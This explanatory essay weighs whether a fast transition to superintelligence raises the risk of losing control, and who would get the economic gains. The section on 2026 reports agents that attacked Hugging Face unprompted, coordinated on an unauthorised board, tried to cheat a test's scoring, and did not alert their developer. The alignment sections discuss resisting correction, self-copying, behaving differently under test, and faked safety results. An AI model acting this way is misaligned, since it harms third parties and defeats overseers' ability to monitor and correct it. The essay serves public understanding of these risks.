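Smith doubts that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters as much as people think, because steady progress is already very fast. Patel recalls that in 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and says it has now solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Nobody counts those three years as an intelligence explosion. Smith expects that at the present rate AI will surpass people in most fields within "a fairly small number of years", and that robots will follow.

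This weakens the link between superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, since people might live to see machines that far outdo them even if r is well below 1. But with steady progress, getting from automated research to superintelligence could take considerably longer than two years, and much of that progress would depend on companies continuing to buy more chips. A shortage of money or electricity could slow progress before AI reached that level.

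Even if AI improves steadily, adopting it could change little in an industry for years and then a great deal at once. Smith points to electrification, which brought rapid gains only once electricity was useful enough to justify replacing older equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

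AI might also improve mainly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that make software more efficient from the broad ones that other work requires. Today's systems are already uneven, and a company could make rapid gains in its own research while its models remained mediocre at other jobs. That wouldn't amount to superintelligence, even if benchmark scores rose steeply.

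People and institutions move the slowest. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their accelerated decade to a century of normal invention with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. During the covid pandemic, the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The agency must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may partly explain the delay. Fifteen days adds little when a drug takes a decade to develop, but it is two-thirds of the time the tenth doubling takes at r = 1.5.

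## Does a faster transition make losing control more likely?

If AI systems improve faster than institutions can respond, people may discover a dangerous fault too late to fix it. This matters because there are reasons to doubt that very capable systems can be relied on to serve human interests.

### Why a superintelligence might act against human interests

Developers shape an AI system's aims indirectly, through training. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they reward behaviour they like, and training strengthens whatever produced it. But many different aims can produce the same behaviour, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A system that aims to help patients and one that aims for a high score would look alike in training if helping patients earned the score. They might act very differently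 in a hospital that didn't score them.

A system could do great harm without being hostile, for example by taking land or energy that people need. A system with almost any aim would have reason to gather resources and, like Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maker, to resist correction. A system far cleverer than people might copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it running.

This reasoning describes a danger but doesn't show how likely it is. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. The reasoning also applies at any speed, since a badly aligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous if people had taken 30 years to build it. Speed matters only if it affects people's chances of finding and correcting the misalignment first.

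### Less time to test and correct

If developers need four months to train a model, test it and fix the problems they find, a two-year transition has room for six rounds and a ten-year transition has room for 30. Each round in the faster transition must therefore cover five times as large a gain in capability. Automated tests would shorten the rounds, but AI progress might also be speeding up. In the model of recursive self-improvement with r at 1.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, the tenth and eleventh doublings of software efficiency together take about six weeks. By the time evaluators finished a six-week test, the company would already have a more advanced system.

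Leading models can also often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model as evidence. Evaluators therefore need to observe models in ordinary use as well. They can find rare faults quickly by running thousands of copies at once, but some problems take time to appear however many copies are running. For example, a week of testing would not reveal that a hospital's staff stop checking an AI system's advice after a year of good results.

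Amodei thinks extra time for alignment work has become much more valuable. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can do these things, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

If he is right, the most useful experiments need models close to the dangerous level, and a rapid transition would leave little time for those experiments. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models an 18-month transition in which half of the capability gain comes in the last three months. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger also falls in those three months.

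### AI systems that align their successors

People couldn't do enough safety research in three months, so AI systems would have to do most of it. This is the best hope for making a fast transition safe. If AI systems could do years of capability research in months, they might also do years of alignment research in that time, and a short transition could then include as much safety research as a long one.

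However, AI speeds up research most where results are easy to check, and nobody has an easy test of whether a model shares people's aims. Capability would therefore probably advance faster than alignment. The AI systems doing the research might also be misaligned. If developers rewarded them for convincing safety results, they might learn to produce convincing results whether or not they were true.

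Errors could accumulate over many generations of AI. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on people's aims correctly, the aims would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten generations and a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50. People could catch some errors by inspecting each generation, if they had time. The errors might also shrink, because a more capable system could be better at finding its predecessor's mistakes. No one has yet tested this with systems that outperform their human supervisors in most fields.

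### Warnings that come too late

Even a clear warning is useful only if people can act on it in time. An accident might do little damage but reveal a fault that would be catastrophic in the next generation of AI. Governments can investigate and pass a law if that generation is three years away, but if it is only three months away, they might not even finish investigating before it arrives.

Legislatures are already struggling to keep up. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. In November, Common Dreams reported that Sanders was still calling for a ban, and that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had said Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

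A slower transition would not guarantee better warnings. A sufficiently capable misaligned system would have reason to hide its aims, and experts disagree about whether people would detect them before it was too late. A long period without disaster could also make people complacent. Rendall and colleagues think this has happened with nuclear weapons, where states behave as if deterrence will work forever because it has worked so far.

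### Rivals and caution

Developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they neglect safety, so Rendall and colleagues expect a race to favour those who do. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together on alignment. The least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would do so.

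In Gan's model, a laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' prospects as well as its own. With three laboratories, each considers only a third of the danger its speed adds. The transition takes 18 months with three laboratories and almost 28 with two.

Competition can also offset some of the benefit of safety research. In Gan's model, making that research 25 per cent more productive would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept their original pace. But they respond by going faster, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish developers who want to survive may still accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. The figures in these models come from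 assumptions, but the incentives are familiar from other industries.

Rivalry causes both haste and carelessness, so some of the danger people attribute to speed may come from rivalry. A developer with no competitors could move quickly and still spend heavily on safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race to build a lead over China, then use part of it for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan would work only if the US government wanted to use its lead for safety and China did not start a war to prevent American dominance.

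They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, because they see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's public behaviour is limited evidence about any secret plans. But if the United States declared a race, China would have more reason to join it.

### State hazard and step hazard

The case for going faster is that time also brings danger. State hazard is danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of AI capability. A deployed system has more chances to do harm the longer people use it. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates it with a mountain climb, in which each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch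 climbed.

To calculate the chance of a catastrophe, add up the hazards from every month and every step to get a total, H. Then:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Here e is about 2.718. The formula allows for the fact that a catastrophe can happen only if none has happened already. Suppose state hazard is 0.005 a month, or about a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each month, and that reaching superintelligence takes six steps with a hazard of 0.05 each:

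| | Two years | Four years, nothing learned | Four years, both hazards halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hazard | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Step hazard | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 34% | 42% | 24% |

If people learn nothing from the extra two years, the slower transition is more dangerous, because state hazard doubles while step hazard stays the same. If the extra time allows researchers to halve both hazards, the slower transition is much safer. The two transitions are equally dangerous if researchers reduce both hazards by about 22 per cent. This calculation understates the danger of the slower transition because it applies the reduction from the first day, whereas research in the third year would protect people only from then on.

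More time allows people to learn more about safety from testing, long experiments and early warnings. The main dispute is over how much they would learn. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the hazard of later systems by almost two-thirds. When he sets the benefit of that research to zero in his model of the race, slowing down only makes things worse. He chose the rate of learning to match judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

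### How slower could be riskier

A slower transition would leave people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a superintelligence might help prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with the others, and to increase it otherwise. For instance, if the other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would still reduce the total risk if it cut the risk from AI from 10 per cent to below about 9. Bostrom, in 2014, considered the danger of waiting low compared with that of the transition to superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book.

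Unused hardware could also make a delay dangerous. Suppose governments banned training more capable models for two years, but companies kept buying chips at their present rate. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, companies would have 16 times as much when the ban ended. They could then use it all at once, and AI might pass through several levels of capability before anyone had experience with the levels in between. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control who built it.

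Companies that could not train larger models would probably buy fewer chips, although they would still need many to serve customers. They could also use the extra chips for safety. In Gan's scenario, a company that waited a year could then develop AI at its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. The danger comes mainly from a halt that ends suddenly, since steady but slower progress would not build up unused hardware in the same way.

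A pause could also push AI development into secret projects or less careful countries. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security might move it into military programmes with less public oversight. Each of these would be worse than an orderly slowdown, and some might be worse than no slowdown.

### What happened in 2026

In July, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR, and report on the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents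 spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheats.

The agents often acknowledged in their messages that attacking real companies was outside their assignment, but most continued (Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026)). A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

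The incident is direct evidence that AI systems can pursue a score in ways their developers did not intend, even when they can describe the rule they are breaking, and that a leading company can fail to notice. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

But the agents' goal seems to have been passing a test, which is very different from ruling people. They were not superintelligent. People regained control, nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The agents' behavior is weak evidence about the goals of a far more capable system, which might be trained differently.

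Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

Two months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope or for how it reported its work to users (The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*). OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist through obstacles, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Customers want that persistence, but it can lead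 an agent to ignore a restriction.

Origo adds that GPT-6 Astra followed more safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 was worse by some measures, so alignment can get worse from one version to the next. More encouragingly, OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a launch because of it. Slowing down would help only if companies kept making such decisions when a rival was about to overtake them.

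Anthropic and METR both judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. This is consistent with Amodei's alarm, because he is worried about models that don't exist yet. A favourable assessment covers only the systems assessed, and it goes out of date in half the time if AI develops twice as fast.

### Four views of the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training without understanding the result, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. On this view, a ten-year transition is little safer than a two-year one unless the extra time produces fundamentally better methods. They propose a global ban with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence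 after a very long delay.

Amodei thinks developers can manage the danger if they have enough time. His view assumes that another year or two of work on alignment would make a large difference, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. The experiments Amodei hopes for could provide evidence either way, but they might not reveal a failure that appears only in systems far more capable than people.

Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, calls the extinction thesis "extremely incorrect". Rendall and colleagues cite his earlier work for the idea that a superintelligence might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. They reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that a system might understand morality without acting on it.

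Goertzel accepts that the risks are real and that developers are not careful enough. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) describes evil as something that happens to people, companies or AI systems when they get out of balance, usually because they are struggling with others over limited resources. If so, rivalry between developers might be more dangerous than the speed of their work.

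In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and reject the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They expect its main effects to take decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They think people can keep control through ordinary means such as monitoring, access limits and security, without first solving alignment. If they are right, rapid progress in the laboratory would matter less, because businesses and governments would not give a system important powers until it had proved reliable.

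The July incident counts against the part of this view that relies on slow adoption, since the agents caused trouble during a test, before any customer had adopted them. But it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on ordinary security, because better monitoring might have stopped the attack within hours, even if nobody had improved the agents' aims.

### Expert estimates

Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if the transition goes ahead at full speed. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

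Surveys cover more people, but their results are no clearer. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI, and respondents put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 18 per cent on average. The average was 8 per cent among the most-cited AI researchers and 24 per cent among participants in AGI conferences.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10 per cent for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. The inconsistency suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. Depending on the wording, between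 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The researchers were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

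## Who would get the benefits?

Even if a superintelligence stays under its developers' control, its owners could keep most of what it produces. Most adults get their income by working or by depending on someone who works, and a machine that does the same work for less would put that income at risk.

### From wages to profits

When a law firm drafts contracts with software instead of junior lawyers, money that used to go to the lawyers goes to the software's owner. If this happens across an economy, the labour share falls, meaning that a smaller part of national income is paid for work and a larger part goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and companies.

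Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers get 60. AI then triples output, but the labour share falls to 15 per cent. Workers now get 45 out of 300, a quarter less than before, while income from capital has risen from 40 to 255. Workers would have gained if output had more than quadrupled, or if the labour share had stayed above 20 per cent.

Falling prices could also make up for workers' losses. The totals are in constant prices, so the tripling already allows for the average change in prices, but workers don't buy the average mix of products. If the things they buy become more than a quarter cheaper relative to everything else, 45 will buy more than 60 used to. Housing makes this difficult, because machines can't make more land in the middle of a city. Suppose a worker spent half her pay on housing before her pay fell by a quarter. If the price of housing doesn't change,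 everything else she buys must halve in price for her to break even. If housing becomes 30 per cent more expensive, everything else must become 80 per cent cheaper.

These are averages. If all of the 45 went to a third of the former workforce, each would earn more than twice as much as before, and the other two-thirds would earn nothing. Someone with no income can't buy even cheap food, so she would need free food or money from someone else.

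Machines haven't usually had this effect. As the economist Philip Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful. Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the amount of capital per worker doubles and nothing else changes, then:

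new ratio of capital income to wages = old ratio × 2^(1 − 1/σ)

If capital receives 40 per cent of income and labour 60, doubling the capital per worker raises labour's share to 75 per cent when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, because workers are now the scarce input. When σ is 2, labour's share falls to about 51 per cent, and ten such doublings would lower it to less than 5 per cent. Most estimates put σ below 1. Trammell and Patel accept that this was true in the past, but they expect advanced robots and AI to push σ above 1, because robots that can work without people stay useful however many there are.

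Wages rise in all these cases because each worker has more equipment. They fall only if machines take over tasks that people used to do. In a 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages may rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI, as Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything.

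### Who owns the machines?

A low labour share would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

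But people don't hold the same mix of assets. Poorer Americans' wealth is largely in their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to building robots. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so only their staff and large investors can own shares. Trammell and Patel think the wealth gap would then keep widening, because rich people save more of their income and get better returns. They conclude that a high and progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

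In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies that they have assumed the final outcome. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but says labour's share would approach zero only if people had no advantage left in any task or capital kept growing faster than labour for ever. Capital stops growing once its return is too low to both cover wear and tear and persuade people to save. Fast progress brings that point sooner, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stop.

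If it did, workers in the tripled economy would get between 90 and 120, which is far more than they started with. Albrecht is right that nobody has shown the labour share must fall to zero. But wages in the example fall at any share below 20 per cent, so workers could lose badly even if the share never reaches zero. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, goes further than Albrecht and advises governments not to change their tax systems on the assumption that labour income will decline.

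### Jobs and pay so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August, is the largest test of these ideas in current data. It uses US payroll records from ADP, a company that pays wages on behalf of employers. The study follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

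They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

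The declines in employment came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay didn't show a similar decline. They were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Where people use it to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They also found reasons to suspect AI. For example, the gap persists when technology firms are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same objection about timing.

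Studies from other countries disagree about the young. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, and Bertheau (2026) gives the figures in *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada found the opposite pattern:

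| Country | Measure, from late 2022 to 2026 | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment, ages 22 to 25 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France | Permanent hires, ages 21 to 29 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate, ages 15 to 29 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

In the Canadian row, "more exposed" covers only the jobs in which AI could most easily replace people. Hiring in those jobs fell less than in jobs that AI hardly touches, which suggests that something else was discouraging employers from taking on young people. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the Canadian economists, mentions tariffs, immigration and over-hiring during the pandemic.

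The rest of the European evidence is split too. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14 per cent fall in full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI, while Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young in a study of all 27 member states. Eurofound's main age group was 15 to 29, which could hide a fall among people in their early twenties. Eurofound also classified occupations by actual use of AI, whereas ifo used potential exposure.

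Evidence on pay is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online marketplace, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent in the four months after ChatGPT's release. It also cites Danish and American studies that found no discernible effect on overall employment. The data are consistent with AI eliminating some entry-level jobs, but they rule out a general collapse in work up to mid-2026. They don't show how systems that outperform experienced workers would affect jobs or pay, because employers have never had such systems.

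### Differences between countries

The theory predicts worse outcomes for poor countries than for poor people in rich ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers and could import the machines and methods to make those workers productive. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that full automation would remove this advantage, because a company choosing where to put a robot factory would no longer need cheap labour. Minerals and sunshine might attract some investment, but owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

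*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes how exclusion could begin before robots replace anyone. Lechuga López and Lara expect AI systems to take over decisions about credit, insurance and contracts, and to favour people whose identity and transactions a computer can verify. They call people who can't be verified in this way economically invisible. For example, a woman who sells vegetables for cash may be a reliable borrower, but an automated lender has no records to show it and turns her down. Without a loan she can't expand or build up a record, so the next lender turns her down too.

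They offer this as a hypothesis, without measurements. AI can also have the opposite effect, as attempts to identify poor households from mobile phone data in Togo and Bangladesh showed. Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures. In the best, expert knowledge is cheap everywhere and location no longer matters. In the worst, the world economy no longer needs most people in poor countries, even as people to exploit. They think the middle one is most likely, in which people and firms that are already well placed gain most and everyone else slowly loses relevance.

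The history of HIV treatment shows how long a life-saving invention can take to reach the poor. In 1996, researchers showed that a combination of three drugs could keep people with HIV alive, and the American death rate from the disease fell by almost half within a year. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350. Yet at the end of 2003, seven years after the discovery, only about 400,000 of the roughly 6 million people in low- and middle-income countries who needed treatment were receiving it, according to the World Health Organization.

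The price was only part of the problem. Patients also needed clinics, foreign donors were slow to pay, and South Africa's government doubted the drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that South Africa's delay in providing treatment between 2000 and 2005 led to more than 330,000 deaths. Treatment spread once donors and governments committed to it, and about three-quarters of people with HIV now receive it.

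This delay came after the discovery, but a superintelligence could shorten the time before one. Advocates of speed can fairly answer that if the delay stays the same, a cure that scientists find ten years sooner also reaches Malawi ten years sooner. But the delay might grow if the same transition left poor countries with less to sell and less influence over donors.

### Power without workers

Workers have influence partly because employers and governments need them. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months and won limits on studios' use of AI. The strike worked because the studios still needed scripts from people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler with automated factories and a robot army would need far fewer of them.

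Some scholars think democracy depends on workers being economically necessary. They argue that industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to a mass of workers who could organise, so ordinary people would lose political power once their work was no longer needed. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which may remain widespread, and that a society could deliberately arrange for ordinary people to keep some power. They compare this to going to the gym after physical work has disappeared. The comparison is a little too optimistic, because people can start exercising whenever they like, but a population that has lost its power may be unable to regain it.

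*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, in which they gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome over the next five years if organisations continued as they were. With practical precautions, five remained above 10 per cent, including the centralisation of power and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment.

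The definition of "catastrophic" makes these figures hard to interpret. It includes more than a million deaths, irreversible authoritarian rule, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about 0.1 per cent of world GDP. An expert who expected a costly wave of unemployment and one who expected a permanent dictatorship could have given the same answer. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of expert beliefs and warn against reading them as measured frequencies. The comparison between risks is more useful, because the experts thought ordinary precautions would leave these two risks higher than most of the others.

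Money can't fully compensate people for a loss of power. People living on a generous allowance from the owners of the AI systems would still depend on those owners' goodwill. According to a standard theorem in economics, a government can, under certain conditions, achieve any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economies* that this may fail when people care about rights that no quantity of goods can replace, when AI systems can change what people want, or when they outperform the institutions that are supposed to check them.

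### What speed adds

Concentrated ownership would cause problems even in a transition that took 50 years. A rapid one would add several more, including a direct risk to wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall well before machines can do everything if automation outpaces investment. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs before anyone has built the factories and equipment they need to be productive there. Slower automation gives investment time to keep up.

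Speed also determines who bears the loss. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year. If half of all jobs disappeared over 20 years, retirements alone could account for all of them, as long as young people trained for something else. If the same jobs disappeared over two years, retirements would account for only a tenth, and the rest would be lost by people who still needed them.

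Governments would lose revenue at the same time. Rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages, and Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that this revenue may shrink just when people most need help. In the example of the tripled economy, a 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18 before the change and 13.5 after it. The government could tax something else, but agreeing on a new tax system and setting up the offices to run it usually takes years.

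Delaying new rules would weaken the people asking for them. While firms still depend on workers, a strike or an election can force a bargain over who will own the machines. After firms have automated the work, strikers have nothing to withhold, and the new owners have more money to spend on lobbying. Capital would also become harder to tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax on capital, so the investor puts all new money into the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade, compared with no more than a year at a return of 100 per cent.

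Speed might be less damaging than this for two reasons. Slow adoption could stretch a two-year transition in the laboratory into ten years of change in offices. Governments can also respond faster to a sudden shock than to a gradual one. American manufacturing towns declined for decades without much help, but in March 2020 Congress approved payments to most of the population less than three weeks after the declaration of a national emergency. A slow fall in hiring may be especially easy for politicians to ignore, because nobody is made redundant. However, a government can make emergency payments without changing the distribution of ownership.

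### Could the remedies be ready in time?

Making up workers' losses would take only a small part of the gains. In the tripled economy, workers have lost 15 and owners of capital receive 255, so a 6 per cent tax on capital income, or a public fund that owned 6 per cent of the capital, would restore what workers lost. Giving workers back their original 60 per cent share would take more than half of capital income.

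A windfall commitment is the quickest remedy to adopt. A company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, for instance half of all profits above 1 per cent of world GDP. No company has come near that threshold, which is a little over $1 trillion a year, so signing costs almost nothing today. If a company made profits equal to 5 per cent of world GDP, it would owe 2 per cent of world GDP, several times the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme poverty.

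Getting the company to pay is difficult. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything beyond that to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it abolished the cap in a restructuring that left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. That stake may prove extremely valuable, but OpenAI changed the promise before any investor had reached the cap. A legally enforceable commitment would be stronger, as long as courts still had the power to enforce it against the company.

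Public ownership funds have a better record once they exist, though they have been slow to start. Oil companies struck oil off Norway in 1969, but parliament didn't create the country's oil fund until 1990, and the government first paid into it in 1996. Alaska was quicker, setting up a fund in 1976, eight years after the discovery of its largest oilfield, and paying residents their first dividend in 1982. Both had time because oil is extracted over decades. Governments can acquire shares much faster. In August 2025, the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel after a few weeks of negotiation. But it had no obligation to share the proceeds with citizens, so a law requiring dividends matters as much as owning the shares.

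A public fund would also pay less by buying shares before a boom, because once investors expect a company to automate much of the economy, its share price will include the expected profits. The risk is that the boom never comes and the fund has paid too much.

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Governments could deliver one quickly. In 2020, the United States made its first covid payments about two weeks after the president signed the law, and Togo sent emergency cash to people's mobile phones within about five weeks of its first case. Governments could borrow for these temporary programmes, but a permanent basic income needs lasting revenue, and as wages shrink, that revenue has to come from something other than taxes on wages.

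*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes moving the main burden of taxation from work to consumption, which would include AI services that people consume but not AI that firms use as productive equipment. A family's AI tutor might be taxed, for example, while a factory's robots would not. This would work as long as people consumed much of what the economy produced. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. Taxing human consumption might then raise too little, and governments would have to tax the AI systems.

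Trammell and Patel would tax capital itself, but Albrecht objects that this hurts workers for as long as their wages depend on having plenty of equipment. Both arguments can be right at different times. A tax that starts too early discourages investment that would raise wages, but if legislators wait too long, the capital can leave or its owners can block the law. A slow transition gives legislators years to find the right moment, but in a fast one they might have to vote before the evidence was clear. They could instead pass the tax now and let it take effect only if labour's share of income fell below a set level, though statisticians take months to measure that share and often revise it.

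All these remedies work best in countries where the companies are based. A basic income in the United States would do nothing for a farmer in Malawi, whose government can't tax a data centre in Texas. Unless rich countries agreed to share their revenue, she would rely on cheaper goods, foreign aid or a company's promise to share its windfall. Such a promise could cover the whole world without a treaty, but courts in a country where she can't vote would have to enforce it.

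## What would waiting cost the people alive today?

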